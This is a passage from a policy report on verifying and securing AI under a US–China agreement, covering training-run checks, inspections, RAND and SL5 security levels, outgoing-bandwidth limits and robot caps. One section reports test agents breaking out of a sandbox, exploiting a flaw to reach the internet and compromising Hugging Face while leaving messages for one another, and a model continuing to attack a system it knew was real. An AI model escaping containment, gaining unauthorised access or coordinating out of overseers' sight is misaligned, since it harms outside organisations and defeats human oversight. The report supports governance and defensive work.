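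Deliberate deception is a bigger problem. An operator could submit code that appears to train a model but actually copies finished weights hidden in the training data. Putting the data in a random order that the operator can't choose defeats any trick that depends on a particular sequence. But this doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues list several other tests but don't know which combination would be enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends spot checks to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Its method lets a customer check a company's work inside a protected area of a chip, so a rival state could use the method only if it trusted the chip.

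Sampling also works less well for research. If a cluster runs 500 small experiments in a week and one is forbidden, inspectors who rerun five have a 1% chance of choosing it. They would have to rerun 480 for a 96% chance. They would be much more likely to catch a large violation. If a forbidden run used 5% of the cluster's computing and inspectors sampled by computing time, 100 samples would have a 99% chance of including part of it. The small experiments that lead to a better method would therefore be much easier to hide than the training run that uses it.

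Inspectors who sample forbidden work still have to recognise it as forbidden. A successful rerun shows that the declared code produced the declared result, but somebody has to read the code and decide whether it is alignment research, forbidden capability research or both. If the code is a trade secret, the inspecting state would have to write an automated test to decide this, for research that nobody has done before. Limits on what a model can do are similarly hard to check, because, as MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification notes, AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

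### What engineers have built

According to IFP, most of the promising verification methods have no working prototype, and barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, a count it calls optimistic. Security features in chips are the main exception. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that existing chips can prove to an outsider that they are genuine and show what code is running in a protected area. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions of these features would withstand a determined state.

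The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot compares results using a statistical method that tolerates small differences. Amodo has also built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays.

Other parts have gone less well. One idea is to erase a rack's memory regularly, so that a secretly trained model can't accumulate there. In an early test of one method, Amodo took about 24 hours to erase a rack in a way that an outsider could verify, and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. *Fides*, which describes an open-source software version of a network tap, reports that Amodo reviewed 17 strands of engineering work and found that most had not started or were not on track.

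Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet tested their complete gateway. A software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They point out that other engineers have built hardware that filters traffic at that speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps on the faster network inside a cluster are further off. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open questions, including whether the light signal would need amplifying after a splitter divides it and whether factories could make enough taps in time.

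Researchers also need data on attempted cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites electrical recordings from H200 chips whose operators hid periods of training inside declared customer work. Such recordings let researchers measure how often a detector misses a known violation, though a state would probably try harder to disguise one.

A single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack can cost over $3 million, so few research groups can afford to experiment on current hardware. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions. It proposes a contest in which teams would each run a small cluster, make mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. The contest would test methods against people trying to defeat them, which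 most tests so far have not done.

IFP also wants a consortium of government, industry and nonprofits to build a fully verifiable data centre. The project would test whether a complete system could run frontier AI at an acceptable cost, since parts that work separately may prove slow, expensive or insecure when combined. American intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade the data centre's checks. IFP expects a complete prototype to require several rounds of pilot projects.

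Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives an optimistic estimate of the eventual cost. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more, which is $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. That is cheap if the equipment works, but nobody has yet built a complete system to check the estimate against.

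### Sending inspectors instead

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments don't have to wait for any of this equipment. In what they call whole-lab inspection, American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. The inspectors would have read-only access to code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip use, and could question staff and examine the data centres. AI agents would search the records and pass anything suspicious to the inspectors. Choussat and Khoja say that companies already keep most of these records, and that most companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes.

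Inspectors like these could read a team's plans, ask why it wants to run an experiment and see how the results affect later work. This would give them a much better chance of recognising forbidden research than automatic reruns, which can only produce a pass or a fail. Choussat and Khoja think inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules, such as limits on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or on which skills a company may train.

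This approach could start without new technology. Baker and colleagues also consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple, and IFP agrees that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to use intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections. But the records would come from systems that the inspected company controls. A government that wanted to cheat could keep a project off those systems, and read-only access wouldn't reveal what was missing. To know that the logs covered every chip, inspectors would still need independent measurements from meters and taps. They would also depend on AI agents to read far more material than people could, and a state would try to deceive those agents.

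Choussat and Khoja point out that for more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand, which is good evidence that rivals can accept inspectors at sensitive sites. But inspectors can count warheads without learning how they work, while judging an AI experiment requires understanding it. Whole-lab inspection looks most convincing as a temporary measure against large violations, such as an unapproved frontier training run at a known company. Choussat and Khoja expect governments to use the time it gains to develop better verification.

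They also argue that companies would lose few additional secrets, because employees already move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into computers. Much knowledge clearly does reach China already, but the Chinese lag that ChinaTalk estimates suggests American companies still know things their rivals don't. A spy may get a fragment of code and have to guess what it does, whereas an inspector could read all the code and the record of failed experiments, and ask the engineers to explain them.

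The harm from inspectors learning about a country's research methods depends on the agreement. Plan A would make nearly all AI research public anyway, so inspectors would learn little extra about methods. Under an agreement that kept methods secret, the harm could be large, especially for the leading country. A shared limit on capabilities would make those secrets less valuable while it lasted, but the rival would keep what it had learned if the agreement collapsed.

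### More certainty, more exposure

Arms-control negotiators have faced this trade-off before. In early 1963, according to the security policy publication War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections would have helped settle doubtful cases, but they would also have given each side an opportunity to spy. The two governments disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

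The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because a state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Satellites can count missile silos, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to enter a factory full of commercial secrets to find out which. This is one reason the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing system of inspections.

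A large data centre is easy to see, but its chips may serve customers, a research team and the military. An inspector who wants to confirm the size of a training run may also learn how quickly the country could redirect its chips in an emergency and which sites do secret work. Even narrow reports, taken together, could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and an intelligence agency could combine this with satellite images, hiring records and power use. Better AI would help inspectors find violations, but it would also help them extract secrets from the same data, including data they had collected years earlier.

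The article in War on the Rocks therefore proposes that inspection systems separate evidence of compliance from other information, and let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Hashes and pass-or-fail results are an attempt to do this. The article treats such systems as unproven against a hostile state.

A failed check would make the separation hard to maintain. If one honest rerun in 100,000 failed because of a faulty chip or an incomplete record, 3,200 reruns a day would produce about one false alarm a month. Inspectors couldn't tell from a bare "fail" whether they had found a fault or a secret project, so they would ask to see more. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first request an explanation, then move to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. The two governments would need to agree beforehand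 how much an inspector may see at each stage. Otherwise an operator could blame every failure on a fault, or an inspecting state could use every fault as a reason to look at the code.

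## What security would the clusters need?

Inspectors and meters can show whether a cluster follows the rules, but they can't stop someone from stealing what it produces. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could run the model on hidden chips, where no agreement could be enforced. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that the thief would need only the network's design, which the weights might reveal, and enough compute for inference. A secure research cluster would hold some of the world's most capable models, possibly including models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It would therefore have to withstand foreign intelligence services and contain the AI systems inside it.

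### What needs protecting, and from whom

Model weights are the easiest asset to guard because they are large files that can stay in one place. Unpublished methods are harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways they could leak, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to reveal some methods.

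Experiments need protection from sabotage as well as theft. Suppose the university team from the earlier example finds that its lie detector catches 60% of a model's lies, and someone changes the records to show 99%. The two governments may then raise the capability ceiling because of a false result. A company eager to train its next model would have a motive to falsify the records, and so might a misaligned AI.

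The host government could tamper with the monitoring equipment to hide cheating, and the inspecting government could use it to spy.

| What needs protecting | Who might attack it | If all research is published |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rival states, criminals, bribed staff, the AI systems themselves | Still secret |
| Unpublished methods | Rival states, competitors, departing staff | Little left to steal |
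| Accuracy of experiments | Rival states, insiders, AI systems under study | Outsiders can repeat the work and notice sabotage |
| Monitoring equipment | Host government, inspecting government, AI systems under study | No change |

Publishing nearly all research, as Plan A proposes, would therefore leave the clusters with fewer secrets to protect, and researchers could talk freely about most of their work. The clusters would still have to protect the model weights, and publication could even make those more attractive to steal. A hidden project with few chips could read about every published method and still be unable to train a frontier model, so stolen weights would give it what it lacked.

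### RAND's five security levels

After interviewing 32 experts, RAND proposed five security levels for AI developers. Each level corresponds to a more capable class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
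| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The layers have to cover very different attacks. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover, and excellent software security doesn't protect against a bribed technician. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

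A cluster that has to keep out American or Chinese intelligence needs SL5 by definition. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Even an SL5 system is only one that could plausibly be claimed to stop *most* top-priority state operations.

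RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power within their own borders. Plan A would put data centres in many countries, so an American company with weights in a foreign data centre would have to protect them from the host government as well as from covert theft.

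### Inside an SL5 building

The most detailed design so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025 that works with security staff from the frontier companies. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a preliminary version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget may be too low. At the chip prices given earlier, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, so a state could spend more than $1 billion to steal what they produce and still spend less than the chips cost.

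The building would follow American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. It would have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes required them, and shielding to stop equipment from leaking radio signals that an eavesdropper could decode. Wireless devices would be forbidden. People would enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so that nobody could slip in behind a colleague. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. Important operations on the weights would also need two people's approval.

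The computers would have no connection to outside networks. Within their own network, the weights would be stored in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building. An enclave would run only code that staff had tested and cryptographically signed, and researchers couldn't write and run code there interactively. Elsewhere in the network, researchers could work more freely, and AI systems could run their own experiments in confined environments.

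The chips should keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor, check one another's identity before exchanging anything, and resist physical tampering. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate general-purpose processor for some of these protections, and manufacturers generally don't claim to protect against physical attacks. Buyers would also have to inspect components for tampering, for instance with X-rays, and check their suppliers' suppliers.

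Data from outside is another risk, because text or code may contain hidden instructions for an AI or examples that teach a model bad behaviour. Under the draft, clusters would hold incoming data in a separate area until automated tools had screened it, and people would review suspicious cases. But nobody can reliably detect such material when it comes from a sophisticated attacker. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

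This version of the draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI, which is its most important gap for a secure research cluster. It describes misaligned AI as a distinct kind of insider threat and notes that many defences against states would also help against it. But a cluster that studied deceptive models would need specific measures from the beginning.

### How far companies have got

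There is no public sign that any AI company has reached SL5. The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach it within six months of deciding to do so. *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2.

Companies tend to describe particular measures instead of claiming one of RAND's levels. Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth under its "ASL-3" security standard, according to MIRI, and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label and doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3. These measures are improvements, but they don't show that the company could withstand a top-priority operation by a state.

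Formal standards are also at an early stage. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, includes presentations on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a draft NIST reference design that compares the security of AI data centres with that of older supercomputers. IFP recommends that American agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the highest level.

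Sites that only run finished models are easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that uses data diodes (devices that let data travel in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly. According to the report, engineers could build it today with proven technology. But the design requires fixed software and limited connections, so it would suit a government that wants to run one model in an emergency much better than it would suit a laboratory that changes its code every day.

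### Narrow outgoing links

Most defences try to keep an intruder away from the weights. A limit on outgoing data assumes that an intruder may reach them and makes copying them too slow to be useful. A model with ten trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 10 terabytes. The time needed to send it out depends on the link:

| Outgoing link | Time to copy 10 terabytes | Total data per day |
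|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 270 terabytes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 116 days | 86 gigabytes |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 32 years | 864 megabytes |

The limit has to be built into the hardware, so that an attacker who controls every computer in the cluster still can't raise it. Such a limit works even if nobody notices the theft. MIRI traces the proposal to Greenblatt in 2024.

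Astral Codex Ten writes that copying a model out of a Plan A site over the network would take decades. At the limit of one megabyte per second in the project's transparency plan, copying about 630 terabytes would take 20 years, so the claim holds only for very large models. A thief could copy a 10-terabyte model in under four months, but would have to take over the whole link without anyone noticing, and Plan A would put everything sent out into a public archive.

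A limit of 10 kilobytes per second would still be ample for graphs, tables and written reports. It allows roughly 2,000 tokens of text per second, about as much as one busy chip can produce, so a cluster of 100,000 chips couldn't serve customers over that connection. Finished models would have to be carried to other data centres on encrypted drives, under guard.

The limit on bandwidth would make some research awkward. If the lie-detector team recorded 16,000 two-byte numbers about a model's internal activity for each token, sending out one token's recording would take more than three seconds. The team would have to analyse its recordings inside the enclave and send out only the results. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by summarising results or removing a model's written reasoning before sending out its answers. Any monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run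 inside the enclave too.

Training across several sites might become impossible. Sending one proposed change for each of a trillion weights would take more than three years at 10 kilobytes per second. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying drives between buildings once a day as a speculative alternative. A large training run would probably have to fit into one building. This would inconvenience companies, but it would help governments that wanted to limit the size of training runs by dividing the chips among separate sites.

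A narrow link protects small files much less. A 100-kilobyte description of a training method could leave in ten seconds, and a model with 8 billion weights, at one byte each, in about nine days. Someone could also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, without copying the weights. The bandwidth limit doesn't prevent sabotage through incoming data, and a misaligned AI might be able to do harm with a short message. People could also carry weights out on a drive, so Plan A includes searches at the door.

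RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Much of this disagreement may depend on the kind of site. A company that serves millions of customers needs a wide connection, but a research cluster that mainly sends out findings can manage with a very narrow one.

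### AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026 containment failed at two leading companies while they were testing their models' hacking skills. Companies usually turn off some safeguards for these tests to find out what a model can do without them. Safety then depends on keeping the model inside its test environment, or sandbox.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had got out of a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They were searching for the answers to their test and had inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

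OpenAI's later technical report describes several missed warnings. In May a team saw agents (AI models working on tasks by themselves) use the internet without permission and leave messages for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after agents had gained administrator control of it, then made repairs and resumed testing two days later. Agents got out again on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its own.

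Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join these exchanges the longer they worked. A badly designed experiment can therefore be a security risk, even if nobody has tampered with it.

OpenAI has since restricted outgoing connections and begun running risky code on more strongly isolated machines, with two separate layers of network controls. It is also expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning, using its own models to test its defences, and centralising incident response.

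OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, so they hadn't broken out of containment. They mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One older model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three cases.

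The two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first evidence of them, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks of outside testing companies. The incidents also led to a temporary halt in training and organisational changes, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

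An SL5 network has no outside connection, so it would have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face. But the agents had also taken control of a service inside OpenAI's own network, and an intruder in that position at a research cluster might corrupt other teams' experiments. The draft's separate enclaves and confined environments should limit the damage, provided they don't all rely on the same shared service. Anthropic's case shows that somebody has to check that a supposedly isolated machine is isolated before each dangerous test, and keep checking.

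Both companies told the European Commission about the incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission asked them for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. It also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

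Some lawyers say the EU's AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the law would apply to a research model only after containment had failed, so rules for a secure research cluster would have to apply much earlier.

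On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the Hugging Face breach. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require large developers to have technical means of throttling their AI systems.

### Letting the rival in

An SL5 site is meant to keep out the most capable states, but an international agreement would require it to admit inspectors from one of them. Under the SL5 draft, an American inspector at a Chinese site, or a Chinese inspector at an American one, would presumably need a permanent escort. The inspectors' equipment would also be a problem, because RAND's SL5 measures allow hardware only from the organisation itself or an extremely reliable source, and neither government would describe the other that way. A verification device may also have to send its readings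 abroad, but the draft forbids outside connections.

Inspectors may also want to see the site's defences, because an AI that escaped from one country could harm the other. But a detailed account of those defences would help a spy, and RAND recommends keeping it secret at SL4 and above. Suppose the Chinese host finds a serious flaw that will take two weeks to repair. Telling the American inspectors would give their intelligence service two weeks to use the flaw, but if the host says nothing, the inspectors may believe that the models are secure when they aren't. The two governments could agree that the host must stop dangerous experiments immediately and explain the flaw after repairing it, but an unexplained shutdown would reveal that something was wrong.

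One compromise is to keep foreign equipment at the edge of the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) places its gateway there, so no foreign device has to touch the AI chips. But a research cluster with no outside link has no traffic at its edge to monitor. Monitoring would be most informative at the boundary around the weight enclaves, but a foreign device there would be deep inside the protected area.

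Both governments could examine the equipment before anyone installed it. Suppose the inspecting state supplies 40 identical devices, and the host picks 20 at random to take apart and installs the rest. If the inspecting state has hidden spying hardware in five of them, the host has about a 98% chance of finding at least one. If it has altered only one, the chance is 50%, and one altered device may be enough for spying. Taking devices apart also doesn't help much if they all share a subtle flaw that only one government knows about. Simple devices with public designs would reduce this risk because they would have fewer places to hide anything.

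The reruns that check a site's records could take place in a room that neither government controls alone. A two-person rule, with one person from each country, could work well. MIRI's proposal for checking data centres includes other suitable precautions: isolating the equipment from outside networks, physically monitoring it and wiping its memory afterwards.

However, a neutral room would contain the weights that the rest of the building protects, so it would need the same shielding, guards and limits on outgoing data as an enclave. The host would probably never let the machines leave intact. Either government could stop the checks by withdrawing its staff. Anything both governments trust would be a valuable target for a third state, or for an AI that could benefit from a false "pass".

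Whole-lab inspection, in which foreign inspectors read code and internal messages, is the least compatible with SL5. If all research were public, security at the site could focus on keeping the inspectors away from the weights. If methods were secret, the governments would have to accept weaker verification or weaker secrecy.

The conflict is less severe if both countries have similar models. Under a shared capability ceiling, China would learn less from American weights about what is possible, and it could use many of the models as a paying customer anyway. Theft would still matter, since someone with the weights could run the model without monitoring and remove its safeguards. But each government would lose less from a theft than it would in a race.

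*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research done now could reduce both the cost of future verification and the security concerns it raises. IFP recommends that the United States and China use their existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. A modest first project would be a shared test room with no valuable model in it, where each side could try to spy on the other. Both sides could learn which compromises work before anything important depended on them.

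### Time, money and the burden on researchers

Governments couldn't create SL5 clusters quickly after signing an agreement. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies have to plan suitable buildings and order hardware years in advance, and that chip security features take years to develop. Monitoring equipment may be ready sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's should take one to two years. If the governments signed a deal in 2027, they would probably have to begin with less secure sites and restrict the most sensitive models to a few of them.

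The monitoring would be cheap compared with the data centre. Cankaya estimates that devices on the outside link would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's cost, and devices on the internal links about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million for the outside link and $20–150 million for the internal links. The cost of SL5 itself is much less clear, because it includes new chips, special construction, vetting and guards.

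Lost computing time could also be expensive. If 100,000 chips cost $3 billion and last five years, each idle day wastes about $1.6 million of hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that such losses complicate decisions about containing and recovering from an incident, and that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue in June faced this kind of decision. A regulator could make such decisions easier by requiring an automatic pause after certain alerts, whatever the cost.

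Security also takes up researchers' time. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its stricter controls would slow its research while it repaired the flaws. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity much more than SL3, and SL5 would reduce it further. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this was neither feasible nor necessary. Better software for working with the weights could reduce the conflict between security and research, because most researchers don't need to copy a model to study it.

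A slower pace matters less when no competitor can use the delay to get ahead, and the agreement is meant to slow capability research. But the same rules would also slow alignment research, some of which needs especially close access to the weights. The SL5 draft puts interpretability inside the enclaves, along with training, where every piece of code must be tested and signed. Suppose a researcher wants to make 20 small changes to a lie detector, each depending on the result of the last. This might take an afternoon at an ordinary laboratory, but it would take four working weeks if each change needed a day for approval. The researcher could make most of the changes on a smaller, less sensitive model outside the enclave, but would still have to test the detector on the frontier model.

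## Why control robots as well as chips?

The limits described so far apply to computers. Plan A would also limit robots, because it allows AI to become about as capable as the best human experts while the supply of chips keeps growing. AI at that level could both write software and run factories. A halt like the MIRI agreement needs a robot limit less, because it would stop companies from developing such AI.

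### Robots that build robots

Today a company that buys twice as many machines gains little if it can't find people to run them. If AI could control robots as well as people control their own hands, companies could build robots to do that work. Robots would build factories, which would make more robots to build further factories, as well as chips for the AI that directs them. Researchers call this an industrial explosion, in which the speed of growth would depend on how quickly the machines could reproduce themselves rather than on the supply of human labour.

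Replacing workers with robots could be enormously profitable. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour. It would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. Hardware is less of an obstacle than it may seem, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century. But they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance.

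Binder estimates the speed of an industrial explosion using US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. These show roughly how much steel, electricity and machinery an economy would need to copy itself if robots did all the work. Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The American economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

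Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, reaches a similar figure in a simpler way. Each year, American manufacturing produces output worth about half as much as its buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Factories that ran day and night under skilled AI management might double in one. By comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought thinks growth could accelerate as robots improved, until they doubled in days or weeks. It bases that limit on the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats, which are weak evidence of what engineers could build.

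The early years would be slower. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Humanoid robots need precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, accurate movement. The supply of these gears limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times current output. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time, and prices of physical goods rise at first because investors compete for machinery and builders.

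Some tasks might also be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and Binder calculates that production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. Minerals shouldn't run out soon either, though cheap oil would. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

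All these estimates assume that AI can do essentially all the work. The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but nobody knows when production will be fully automated. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Governments would have little reason to cap robots in that scenario.

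### Why governments might want a limit

Astral Codex Ten uses a hypothetical example to show how quickly an agreement could become unbalanced. The American and Chinese economies start at the same size, but the American one grows by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%. The ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one therefore rises by a quarter each year (2.5 / 2 = 1.25). The American economy is about twice as large after three years and about nine times as large after ten.

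The larger economy could also produce far more weapons and would need few people to make or operate them. A government that saw itself falling behind might leave the agreement while it could still compete. Capping robot growth at the same rate in both countries would make this less likely, though one country could still get more work out of each robot.

A large robot workforce would also weaken the limits on chips. One critic of Plan A guessed that rebuilding a dismantled chip industry would take 10 to 20 years, but robots that worked ten times as fast could do it in one or two. If the agreement fails and governments destroy one another's chips, such robots would make the resulting delay much shorter. The concern is small at first and grows with the number of robots.

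Physical research is also dangerous. Astral Codex Ten warns that someone could make biological weapons with technology developed to cure cancer. Forethought adds that many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity involve controlling new physical infrastructure, which rapid industrial growth would supply sooner.

Some of these arguments support a much stricter limit than Plan A's. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argued that a secret project with a superior AI could take over the robots and drones that Plan A allows. If there were few robots, the project would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice.

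### Permits and special economic zones

Plan A would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where all parties could monitor the factories much as they monitor data centres. Countries would also agree not to increase their production of robots and computing power more than fourfold a year. In the scenario, the American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents.

Companies would need a permit for each robot and could trade them. If a car maker could earn more from a robot than a furniture maker, it could buy the furniture maker's permit, and the total number of robots would stay the same. Demand in the scenario is so strong that a permit costs about $200,000.

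One reviewer of the plan thinks the permit price would be higher, and Binder's example supports this. With a $200,000 permit, the $30,000 robot would cost $230,000 and still pay for itself in about 46 weeks, so companies would presumably bid more. But if competition from robots cut the value of an hour's work to $10, the robot would take more than two and a half years to pay for itself. The permit price therefore depends on how far wages have fallen when companies bid.

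Descriptions of Plan A give several growth rates, which can look contradictory because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | The limit on growth in robot and computing production | 6 months |
| One doubling a year | The approximate economic growth that the limit is meant to allow | 12 months |
| About 85% a year | GDP growth in the scenario around 2032–33 | 13–14 months |
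| About 200-fold in the 2030s | Growth in world GDP over the whole decade | 16 months |

The second figure comes from Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, in which he says the cap is not one of Plan A's core principles. The third comes from Rodriguez and Cox's summary. The fourth comes from a footnote in the scenario, as quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

Robots can multiply faster than the economy grows while they do only a small part of its work. If they do 5% of the work and their number quadruples in a year, total output rises by only 15%, assuming everything else stays the same. Once robots do a third of the work, quadrupling them doubles total output. Beyond that point, the economy would more than double each year unless governments tightened the cap or each extra robot added less value than the last. The value added by each extra robot will probably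 fall somewhat, because goods become cheaper as robots make more of them. Binder therefore measures physical output instead of GDP.

The fourfold limit may also be looser than it sounds. AI computing capacity already grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the limit would not slow the recent trend. If Binder is right that an automated economy using present methods can double only about once a year, the robot limit would matter mainly in the first years, when robots are few and can multiply quickly. It would matter again later if AI invented much faster ways of making things.

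### Today's robots

Factories worldwide had just over 4 million industrial robots in 2024, about 10% more than a year earlier, according to the company Abdul Latif Jameel. At that rate there would be nearly 5 million in 2026. The American cap alone, 80 million robots, would be more than 16 times that. Reaching 80 million would take the world almost 30 more years at 10% growth a year, but only about two if the number of robots quadrupled every year.

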